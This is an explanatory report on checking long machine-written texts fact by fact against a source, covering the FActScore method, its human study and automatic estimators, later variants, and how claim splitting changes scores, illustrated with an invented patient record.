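# Checking generated text fact by fact against a source: the atomic-fact method, from biographies to patient records

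## Why long answers are checked one fact at a time

The atomic-fact method measures how much of a long machine-written text agrees with a chosen source. The text might be a biography, an answer to a medical question or a summary of a hospital stay, and it usually comes from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person, or more often another language model, rewrites the text as a list of short statements, each containing one piece of information. A checker then compares each statement with the source, which may be Wikipedia, a news article or a patient's file. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this decompose-then-verify scheme the dominant framework for checking long answers from language models.

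In this report, the response is the generated text being checked, and the source is the document, collection or record it is checked against. A claim is any statement taken from the response for checking, and an atomic fact is a statement that contains a single piece of information. Decomposition means rewriting a text as a list of claims, and the decomposer is the model that does this. The verifier, a person or a model, decides whether the source supports each claim.

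### One verdict for a whole answer

A one-word reply to a quiz question is either right or wrong, but a 150-word biography usually contains both correct and incorrect facts. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which gave the method its present form, gives an example of two generated texts. The source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other. A rule that passes a text only when every fact is supported gives both a score of zero, even though any reader would prefer the first.

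The strict rule also penalizes longer answers more, even when the model is equally reliable. Suppose each statement a model makes has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with ten statements would then be free of errors about 60% of the time, and one with 35 statements only about 17%.

Counting errors by claim and by response can rank models differently. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four of its models on both measures. Its o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did better by claim but worse by response. The differences are small, but a plausible reason for the reversal is that o3 made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and a fuller answer has more chances to include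 an error. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Removing one mistake from an answer that had three lowers the share of false claims, but the answer still counts as containing an error.

A verdict on the whole answer is still useful, because one wrong dose makes a discharge letter dangerous however good the rest is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still tracks whether an answer contains any error. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built a detector that flags an entire response if the evidence against any single claim matches or outweighs the evidence for it. The detector first splits the response into claims, because correct material hides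 an isolated error when the text is judged as one unit. An editor who has only a verdict on the whole answer still has to find the mistake, whereas a list of claim verdicts shows where it is and can always be combined into a verdict on the whole.

### Why shared words are a poor guide

For years, the standard automatic check on generated text was to count the words it shared with a reference, meaning a text that a person wrote for the same task. The check is based on precision, the share of a text's content that is correct, and recall, the share of the content it should have that it does include. BLEU, a score from machine translation, computes the share of words and short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. The most common form of ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, combines precision and recall of such sequences into one figure.

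*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) shows the weakness of scoring text by word overlap with two sentences, "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and "I am not writing my ...". They have opposite meanings but score 0.93 out of 1 on single-word overlap, because the second contains all seven words of the first and adds only "not". The second also keeps five of the first sentence's six two-word sequences.

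In the same study, crowd workers judged, sentence by sentence, whether 235 summaries of news articles were consistent with the articles. The best word-counting score had a correlation of 0.30 with those judgments, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On a second set of 239 more freely worded summaries, the best correlation was 0.13. BERTScore, which can match synonyms because it compares learned representations of words, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.03. The workers agreed with one another only moderately on the first set and less on the second, so no metric could have scored very high, but one could have scored well above 0.13.

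Later and related studies also found only a weak link between ROUGE scores and factuality. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark for factuality metrics, reports a correlation of 0.14 between single-word ROUGE and human judgements of factuality. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), on summaries of medical trials, higher ROUGE scores went with better factuality ratings, but the relation was too weak to be statistically significant.

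The main alternative to word counting is to use a language model as a judge. The model reads an answer, usually next to a correct answer or a source, and returns a verdict instead of a count. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people graded 200 short answers to factual questions. Agreement with their consensus was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for a judge built on GPT-4o mini. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE might do better on an ordinary sample.

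Even with better synonym matching, an overlap score would still compare the response only with a reference text, not with the source. The score therefore falls when the response includes a true statement that the reference omits, and rises when a false statement uses the reference's wording.

### Smaller than a sentence

A single sentence can still be too large a unit to check, even though it is smaller than the whole text and easy to separate from the rest. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, a sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A checker could label such sentences "partly supported", but Min and colleagues object that the label's meaning is subjective and that annotators may not agree on when to use it.

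By then, researchers had already used smaller units to grade summaries. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which starts from several summaries of the same material by different people. Annotators list the content units in these reference summaries, each a short phrase or sentence that describes a single fact. Units that occur in more references get more weight. The annotators then mark which units a new summary conveys and compute its score from the sum of their weights.

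This was reliable but expensive, and later work gradually removed the human labour, as Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*. In 2019, Shapira and colleagues dropped the merging and weighting of units. Two years later, Zhang and Bansal generated approximate units automatically from the semantic roles in a sentence (roughly, who did what to whom) and used an entailment model to check which units a summary contained. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. An entailment model estimates how likely it is that the text entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Nawrath and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the units, and human raters found GPT-4's units about as good as human-written ones.

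Their results also include the best evidence for using whole sentences as units. When the task was to rank summarisation systems against each other, plain sentence splitting did nearly as well as hand-written units, with correlations to human scores of 0.93 to 0.97 against 0.95 to 0.99. When the task was to grade individual summaries, and the summaries were short, sentences did much worse, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.70 on the set whose references averaged about 20 words. Ranking systems involves averaging over many texts, which reduces the errors from a crude unit, but a verdict on one patient's summary involves no such averaging. Cost can still be a reason to use sentences. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes a technique that draws many candidate answers to each question and uses whole sentences as units because running a model to split every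 candidate would be too expensive.

Min and colleagues credit the content unit as the model for their atomic fact, but they reversed the procedure. The Pyramid method measures recall by splitting the human reference into units and looking for them in the generated text. Min and colleagues split the generated text instead and check whether a source supports each fact, which measures precision. Because their source was all of Wikipedia, they also needed retrieval, a search that selects the few passages most likely to be relevant to a claim for the verifier to read.

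Many variants have followed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four factuality methods to summaries. All four break the text into atomic claims and verify each one, but they differ in how finely they split the text, where they look for evidence and how they reach a verdict. Some verifiers are entailment models, and others are language models acting as judges. Oukelmoun and colleagues prefer entailment models, arguing that a language model may favour its own output or invent things while judging, costs more to run, and gives results that are harder to reproduce. Researchers also disagree about how small a fact should be.

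### An invented patient

A small example makes the procedure concrete. The patient and her record are invented. The record has five entries:

- type 2 diabetes
- metformin 500 mg twice daily, stopped on 3 May
- rash after penicillin
- no chest pain
- mother had breast cancer

On 10 May a language model writes, "She has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. She has no drug allergies and no family history of heart disease." (Metformin is a common diabetes drug.) These two sentences contain five claims.

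| Claim | Entry that bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She has type 2 diabetes | type 2 diabetes | supported |
| She takes metformin | metformin, stopped on 3 May | contradicted |
| The dose is 500 mg twice daily | metformin 500 mg twice daily, stopped on 3 May | depends on the reading |
| She has no drug allergies | rash after penicillin | contradicted |
| She has no family history of heart disease | none | not mentioned |

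The claim about the dose is harder to judge. It exactly matches the record if it describes her earlier prescription, but it is false if it describes what she takes on 10 May, because she has taken no metformin for a week. The decomposer's wording of the claim determines which reading is checked, probably without anyone noticing. Factual precision, the share of a response's claims that the source supports, is two in five on the first reading and one in five on the second.

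The verdict on allergies takes a small inference, since the record doesn't use the word "allergy" and the verifier has to treat a rash after penicillin as a sign of one. Unlike the two errors above it, the claim about heart disease may well be true. The record's only entry about the family is the mother's cancer, which has no bearing on the claim. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) separates such cases by sorting claims into supported, contradicted and not addressed, whereas many metrics merge the last two as "not supported". Doctors need the distinction to know whether to correct a claim or ask the patient about it.

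Coarser methods do badly on this example. Checking whole sentences gives the response zero out of two, with no credit for the correct diagnosis because it shares a sentence with an error. Counting the words it shares with the record is worse, because the most credit would go to the longest shared stretch, "metformin 500 mg twice daily", even though the patient has stopped taking that drug.

### Splitting the response and splitting the source

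Everything in the table came from splitting the response, so checking it can find statements that should not be there but cannot find omissions. The response leaves out the mother's breast cancer, and checking the listed claims would not reveal this. A response that said only "She has type 2 diabetes" would get a perfect score of one out of one.

To find omissions, the checker has to split the record instead of the response, listing the facts that the response should convey and looking for each one in it. The share found is called coverage, or factual recall. The response fully conveys only one of the record's five entries, the diabetes. It gives the drug and dose from the metformin entry but not the date she stopped taking it, contradicts what the penicillin entry implies, and omits the other two. The checker has to split the response to find the heart-disease claim and the record to find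 the missing breast cancer. Both splits reveal the metformin error, the first as a false claim and the second as a missing date.

Clinicians checking by hand also judge accuracy and completeness separately. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians did this for 104 generated summaries, comparing them with the patients' records. The list of expected facts can also come from a document other than the source. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) take it from the summary that a physician wrote for the same hospital stay. They split both the physician's summary and the generated one into facts, and check each fact against the earlier notes. They warn that a fact without support in the notes is not necessarily wrong, since a physician may know things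 on the day of discharge that nobody had yet written down.

Checkers also often split a long source into passages to make it easier to find the one line that settles a claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues split each source at five levels, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which gives at most 31 passages, and compare every claim with all of them. The passages at each level are roughly equal in length, and the method does not check whether the response conveys each one. Two systems may therefore both "split the source" even though only one can detect that the response left out the mother's cancer.

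## FActScore: the definition, the human study and the automatic version

Min and colleagues defined the atomic-fact method precisely and named its score FActScore. The score is factual precision averaged over many responses, so it describes a model rather than a single text. They graded three AI systems by hand, then built a program to estimate the score without human checkers.

### The formula and its assumptions

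Let *M* be the model, *x* a prompt from some set of prompts, *y* the response that *M* gives to *x*, *A(y)* the list of atomic facts in that response, and *C* the source. For each fact *a*, let *s(a)* be 1 if *C* supports *a* and 0 if it does not. Then:

*f(y)* = (1 / |*A(y)*|) × Σ *s(a)*, summed over every *a* in *A(y)*

FActScore(*M*) = E( *f(y)* | *M* responds to *x* ), taken over all the prompts *x*

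The first line is the factual precision of one response, where |*A(y)*| is the number of facts in the list. The second line is the mean of these values (E stands for expected value) over the prompts that the model answers. If the model abstains, for example by replying that it cannot find anything about the person, the mean excludes that prompt instead of counting it as zero.

Every response counts equally in the mean, however long it is. Suppose a model writes two biographies and declines to write a third. Wikipedia supports 9 of the 10 facts in the first and 20 of the 40 in the second. The model's FActScore is 70%, the mean of 90% and 50%, although Wikipedia supports only 29 of the 50 facts, or 58%.

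The definition uses support by *C* rather than truth in general because sources sometimes disagree, and Min and colleagues wanted the score to depend on a source that its users trust. It rests on three assumptions. The first is that whether *C* supports a fact is beyond debate, or *s(a)* would have no single value. The second is that all facts matter equally, since the formula only counts them. The third is that the pieces of information in *C* do not conflict or overlap, or one passage could support a fact that another contradicts.

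Biographies and Wikipedia nearly meet these conditions. Biographies consist mostly of objective, specific statements, such as a birth date, a job or a film role, and two readers of the same page will usually agree about those. Wikipedia covers people widely and is fairly consistent with itself. These choices don't address the second assumption, which Min and colleagues support only by citing earlier guidelines on evaluating summaries. Their data include a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia in which "ASAP is a TV show" counts as much as the fact that she appeared on it.

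A gap in Wikipedia can also make a true statement look wrong. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. A larger comparison by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, suggests a bigger problem. They checked biographies by several versions of a small open model, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the source, precision was about 20 points lower for every version that wrote at length, and the ranking of the versions changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. An automatic verifier made both checks and may have overlooked evidence in the articles, whereas the annotators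 in the 2023 study could browse all of Wikipedia. Even so, the choice of source changed the scores more than any of the training methods they compared.

### Checking 183 biographies by hand

For the human study, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted the candidates into 20 categories, based on four world regions and five levels of prominence, and sampled evenly across them. They measured prominence by the number of times Wikipedia mentions a person or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was higher. They then sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name, to three systems: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT; ChatGPT; and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

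InstructGPT split each response into atomic facts, and annotators revised the list. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they judged the model's divisions too fine more often than too coarse. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test, gave each fact one of three labels. "Supported" meant that the fact was correct according to English Wikipedia. "Not supported" covered facts that Wikipedia contradicted or did not mention. "Irrelevant" was for facts that did not belong in the biography, whether true or not. The checkers could consult any Wikipedia page but no other source, and they had to set aside what they already knew.

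The work cost $4 per response. Two checkers labelled the same responses for 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, and most of their disagreements concerned facts whose support was debatable. These percentages include some agreement by chance. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions the checkers found for PerplexityAI, would agree on about 55% of the facts.

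The results below leave out the prompts that a system declined to answer, as the formula requires.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score exactly as unsupported facts do. Without them, the scores would be about 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most, because its irrelevant facts were often copied from search results about the wrong subject. When asked about John Estes, for example, it described the actor William Estes. A quarter of its responses contained sentences that were irrelevant in this way, compared with about 1% of ChatGPT's. A fact can also become irrelevant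 because it depends on an earlier mistake. If Ylona Garcia never appeared in a certain show, it no longer matters that the show was on television.

PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% is poor for a system that can search, because it could have scored 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia page. Its citations also didn't indicate which sentences were reliable, since it gave them for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

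Scores were much lower for less prominent people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best known to 16% for the most obscure, and the score of PerplexityAI, which uses search, still fell by half across the same range. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the mix of people. The sample includes as many obscure people as famous ones, so a set of biographies that users ask for would probably score higher.

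All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a response than at the beginning, a decline that a test made up only of short answers would miss. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because early mistakes can lead to later ones.

### Automating the check

At $4 a response, few developers could afford to have people check every new model. Min and colleagues therefore wrote an estimator, a program that approximates the human score. It has five steps, the last of them optional:

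1. The program cuts the response into sentences.
2. InstructGPT receives each sentence with an instruction to break it into independent facts. The prompt includes eight worked examples, one of which the program selects for its similarity to the sentence. In one of the examples, the sentence "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" becomes four facts, one for his nationality and one for each occupation.
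3. A retrieval model searches the person's Wikipedia page, which the program has divided into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns the five passages most relevant to the fact.
4. A verifier model reads the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. Some commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, and for those it looks for the word "True" or "False" in the reply.
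5. A second model checks the fact by a different route. The program hides one token of the fact at a time, and the model estimates how likely the hidden token is, drawing on reference text instead of only on what it absorbed in training. If the average over all tokens is too low, the fact fails. When the program combines both checks in an ensemble, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both.

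The masked-token check can catch mistakes caused by a model's biases. One unsupported fact in the data was that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The True/False verifier accepted it even when given passages, probably because of his name. The masked-token check rejected it because one passage describes him as a Canadian architect.

Min and colleagues also tried replacing the True/False question with an open one. In that version, a model turns the fact into a question, answers it from the passages, and compares that answer with the expected one. This worked less well because the questions were often vague. For example, the model turned "Samuel Oboh is an architect" into a question about his job and answered "Vice President" from the passages. The program then rejected a correct fact because the two answers differed.

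### How close the estimates came

Min and colleagues tested the estimator on the 183 biographies with two verifiers, ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions. The table gives the estimated score minus the human score, in percentage points, so a plus sign means the estimate was too high. The human scores are in brackets.

| Estimator | InstructGPT (42.5) | ChatGPT (58.3) | PerplexityAI (71.5) |
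|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without passages | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| Masked-token check alone | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 |
| LLaMA with retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA with retrieval, plus masked-token check | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT without passages | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval, plus masked-token check | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 |
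| Random labels | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the error rate as less than 2%. That is correct only if one picks the best version of the estimator separately for each system. The best version is the LLaMA ensemble for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and one without the masked-token check for PerplexityAI. The two versions that Min and colleagues recommend, the LLaMA ensemble and ChatGPT with retrieval, are off by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 9.9 and 6.8 points respectively at worst. Someone testing a new model cannot know which version will suit it without human labels, which the estimator was built to avoid. Min and colleagues advise running both recommended versions and reporting how well they correlate.

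Adding the masked-token check can only turn "supported" into "not supported", so it can only lower the score. This helps when the first verifier is too lenient, as LLaMA was on biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT. On PerplexityAI's biographies, LLaMA's overall score was already almost exactly right, and the check made it far too low.

Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT accepted 82% of InstructGPT's facts, almost twice as many as the human checkers did. The random labels in the bottom row came within 8.3 points of the right score for ChatGPT's biographies, hardly worse than ChatGPT with retrieval as the checker. They came this close because the right score was near 50% and wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancelled out. A small error in the total therefore does not show that the verdicts on individual facts are right.

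Both recommended versions ranked the three systems correctly but understated the gap between the top two. PerplexityAI scored 13.2 points above ChatGPT in the human evaluation, but only 7.2 points above it when ChatGPT was the verifier and 2.9 points above it with the LLaMA ensemble. Two systems with similar estimates could therefore differ considerably in a human evaluation.

### The 2023 scores as history

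Min and colleagues used both recommended versions of the estimator to compare 12 models on biographies of 500 more people. Including human-written biographies, there were 6,500 texts, which would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand. Every model scored well below the human-written texts. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but scores for models of similar size from different developers ranged from about 17% to 40%.

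In the results that Min (2023) published with the code, GPT-4 scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as the verifier and 59.9% with the LLaMA ensemble. ChatGPT scored 71.6% and 60.4%, so which model ranks higher depends on the verifier. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all the models, but this only shows that they rise and fall together, which they can do even if one set is much higher. For ChatGPT, the lower figure is probably more accurate, since human checkers gave it 58.3% on the first set of people. GPT-4 was not part of the human study, so its true score could be close to either estimate.

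The released code also departs from the formula in two of its default settings. It lowers the score of responses with fewer than ten facts, and it checks for abstentions only if the user turns that option on. The default source is a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, so the program marks true statements about later events as unsupported unless the user supplies a newer copy.

These scores are for models from early 2023 and don't show how current models perform, but the prompts are still in use. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses the same 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Other evaluations keep the prompts but change the rest of the procedure. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each biography that were relevant to the prompt, checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web, and marked each as true, false or unsure.

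By that method, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made errors in 3.7% of its claims without web access, compared with 24.2% for o3, as OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows. With web access, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The improvement since 2023 is surely large, but subtracting 3.7 from 100 doesn't give a score comparable to ChatGPT's 58.3, because OpenAI's method leaves out irrelevant claims, which lowered the 2023 scores, and accepts evidence from the whole web.

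Small models still do poorly on the task. Amatya and colleagues gave 490 of the biography prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and web searches supported only about 35% of its claims.

### OpenFActScore

Both recommended versions of the original estimator use InstructGPT to list the facts, and one uses a LLaMA model as its verifier, which is no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the program as *OpenFActScore*, which can use any model from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, to list or verify the facts. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. Olmo is the most open of the four because its developers also publish its training data.

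They tested the splitting by using BERTScore to measure how closely each model's facts resembled the list that human annotators had corrected. Gemma scored 0.867 out of 1, Olmo 0.864 and Llama 0.813. Qwen scored only 0.619 because it tended to explain its reasoning instead of just listing facts. The test matched facts to their closest counterparts and kept the best matches, so leaving out some of the facts in a sentence would apparently lower a model's score only slightly.

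To test the checking, they gave each model the facts from the 2023 human study. Compared with the human checkers' scores, Gemma's were 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, 1.7 too high for ChatGPT and 4.2 too low for PerplexityAI. These errors add up to 12.2 points, about the same as for the two original estimators (11.7 for the LLaMA ensemble and 12.7 for ChatGPT with retrieval). Llama 3.1's total was slightly higher, at 13.4. Olmo was far too lenient, scoring 11 to 25 points above the human checkers, even though it was one of the two best models at splitting.

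Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking, then applied both to the biographies that ten of the 2023 models had written. The table shows six of the ten. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further on the output of OpenAI's models, and StableLM is another small open model.

| Model | ChatGPT with retrieval | LLaMA ensemble | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
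| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The new scores correlate above 0.99 with both older sets and rank the ten models in the same order as ChatGPT with retrieval does, but they are much lower. The same GPT-4 biographies score 73%, 60% or 50% depending on the program, so a FActScore means little unless its author names the models that did the splitting and checking.

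Gemma's strictness is unlikely to explain the whole drop. When Gemma checked the human-corrected facts, InstructGPT scored 48.8% and ChatGPT 60.0%, slightly higher than with human checkers. In the full program, they scored 35.9% and 46.5%. The second set covers different people, but they do not seem to be harder cases, since ChatGPT with retrieval gave both systems higher scores there than on the first set. Olmo's way of splitting sentences is a more likely cause, though Lage and Ostermann did not test this separately.

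### A trial on research papers

Min and colleagues ran one small test of their estimator on text other than biographies. They wrote ten prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise research papers on language processing, and used the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field, as the source. They labelled the facts themselves and found support for 66.2% of them. The estimator's figure was 73.6%, 7.4 points too high.

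Min and colleagues describe this error as comparable to those for biographies. It is similar in size and direction to the errors of ChatGPT with retrieval on two of the three systems, but several times larger than the 2% in the abstract. Ten responses from one model are too few to show how well the method would work in a new field. Min and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, and they advise against using the score where facts are nuanced or open to debate, or where the source texts often contradict each other.

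## What counts as one fact

FActScore divides by the number of atomic facts in a response, so the score depends on where one fact ends and the next begins. Min and colleagues don't define what one piece of information is. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could count as one fact or as separate facts about the medal, the event and the year.

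### Four demands on a claim

Researchers word their requirements differently, but most ask for some version of these four:

1. A claim contains one piece of information.
2. It is self-contained, so a reader can understand and check it without seeing the response.
3. It is faithful, meaning that the response really does state it.
4. The claims are jointly complete and leave out nothing that the response states.

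*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates three decomposition errors with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A decomposer that returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" is incomplete, and one that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" is unfaithful. "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" combines two pieces of information in one claim. A good list has four claims, which are that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. Babbage was English, but a decomposer that corrected the mistake would hide it from the verifier.

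The first demand conflicts with the second. In the sentence about the medallist, "she" is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If the claim gives only her name, a page about another Ann Jansson might support it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her, but the verifier then has to confirm her nationality and sport as well as the medal.

According to the invented patient's record, she stopped taking metformin 500 mg twice daily on 3 May, but the response of 10 May includes the claim that she takes it. The table shows the factual precision of the whole response for three ways of splitting that claim.

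| Claims about metformin | Claims in the response | Supported if the dose can be the old one | Supported if the dose must be current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose together | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| Drug; dose | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| Drug; amount; frequency | 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 (17%) |

The same response scores anywhere from 17% to 50%. Finer splitting raises the score on the lenient reading, because each correct detail of a cancelled prescription earns a point, but lowers it on the strict reading, because the verifier counts one mistake several times. Rewriting the dose claim as "On 10 May she takes metformin at a dose of 500 mg twice daily" removes the ambiguity, but the new claim also repeats that she takes the drug.

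Grammar doesn't settle where to split either. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to flag claims with more than one clause. It ignores "and" between nouns, as in "Paris and Berlin", on the grounds that this adds no second statement. It would therefore accept "She has no drug allergies and no family history of heart disease" as one claim, although the record contradicts the first half and contains nothing about the second.

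### How much context to add

The original FActScore prompt tends to produce short claims, some of which overlap. When Wanner and colleagues used it on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, many of the claims repeated an earlier one and added a detail, so an error in the repeated part would count more than once. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators judge claims from 25 responses without knowing which method had produced each claim. The FActScore lists were about as complete as the best of the others, but almost all contained duplication. Some claims were also trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

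Gunjal and Durrett argue that such facts are too small, and propose "molecular" facts, which add only as much context as a claim needs to stand alone. The rewritten claim must mean by itself what the original meant in the response. If several rewritings do this, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support. For a player named Jason Martin, adding "rugby player" is better than adding "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will mention the sport than the club.

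Nobody can count every such document, so two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo approximate the definition. The first has the model judge whether several people or things share a name, and what kind of detail would tell them apart, such as a profession or birth year. The second has it add that detail from the response. A claim about Charles Osgood gets a detail because several people have that name, while one about Julius Robert Oppenheimer stays as it is. The method is for ambiguous names, so it would probably not change the metformin claim, where the unclear part is the date.

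They tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The verifier received the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The table compares molecular facts with unchanged atomic facts and two other rewriting prompts. One comes from the fact-checking system SAFE and mainly replaces pronouns and vague references. The other is a simple instruction to add context.

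| Form of the claims | Average words | All verdicts correct | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple instruction | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

Every kind of added context helped. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but even with them the verifier wrongly accepted about 61% of those claims, and the simple instruction was slightly more accurate overall. The stronger argument for molecular facts is that they add less unnecessary material. When people inspected 25 claims from each method, they found the right amount of context in 13 of the molecular facts, 6 of the SAFE claims and 4 of the claims produced with the simple instruction.

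Unnecessary context can make a correct claim fail. One decomposer turned "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source confirms the date but doesn't say that the album is a compilation, the verifier will reject the claim. To see how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated artificial evidence that left out one such extra detail. After checking the failures by hand, they attributed failures to unnecessary context in 1.7% of claims with the SAFE prompt and 9.6% with the simple instruction. At those rates, biographies with 35 claims each would have about one such failure in every two biographies with the SAFE prompt, and about three per biography with the simple instruction.

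Another approach is to resolve the context before splitting the text into claims. Claimify, which Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson published in 2025, first selects the content to check, then resolves ambiguities, and then extracts claims. Magomere and colleagues object that pipelines with several stages add cost and delay. Their own decomposer takes similar steps in a single model call, using the user's question and the two sentences on either side of the one being split. If this context isn't enough to make a sentence self-contained, the decomposer returns no claims from it. This avoids guesses, but the vaguest sentences in a response then don't affect its score.

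Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fact in Fragments* by alternating between splitting and checking. Their model extracts one fact, checks it, and receives the verdict and the reasons for it as input before extracting the next. For the invented patient, if an earlier check had shown that she had stopped taking metformin, the decomposer could word the dose claim accordingly. The drawback is that a program can't check the facts in parallel, since each one depends on the verdicts before it.

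### Qualifiers and partial credit

The methods above all write claims as sentences, and each sentence passes or fails as a whole. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) instead stores a base statement and attaches its conditions as separate qualifiers. The base statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, and each qualifier gives a time, place, cause or other condition.

They explain the idea with a text of two sentences. The first places France in Europe, and the second gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. They compare three ways of splitting it:

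- RefChecker, which uses only triples, produces four. One is simply "France has population of 64.5 million". A source with a figure that includes the overseas departments would contradict this triple, even though the original sentence is correct.
- VeriScore, which keeps only checkable claims and writes them as full sentences, produces two. The second includes the population, the year and the exclusion, so one wrong detail makes all of it fail.
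- TriQua also produces two facts. The first is a plain triple. The second has the population as its base statement and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion.

TriQua's verifier reads each fact with all its qualifiers, so no context is missing. If the fact fails, the verifier lists the parts that are wrong. The score counts every base statement and every qualifier as one unit:

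TriQuaScore = supported units / total units

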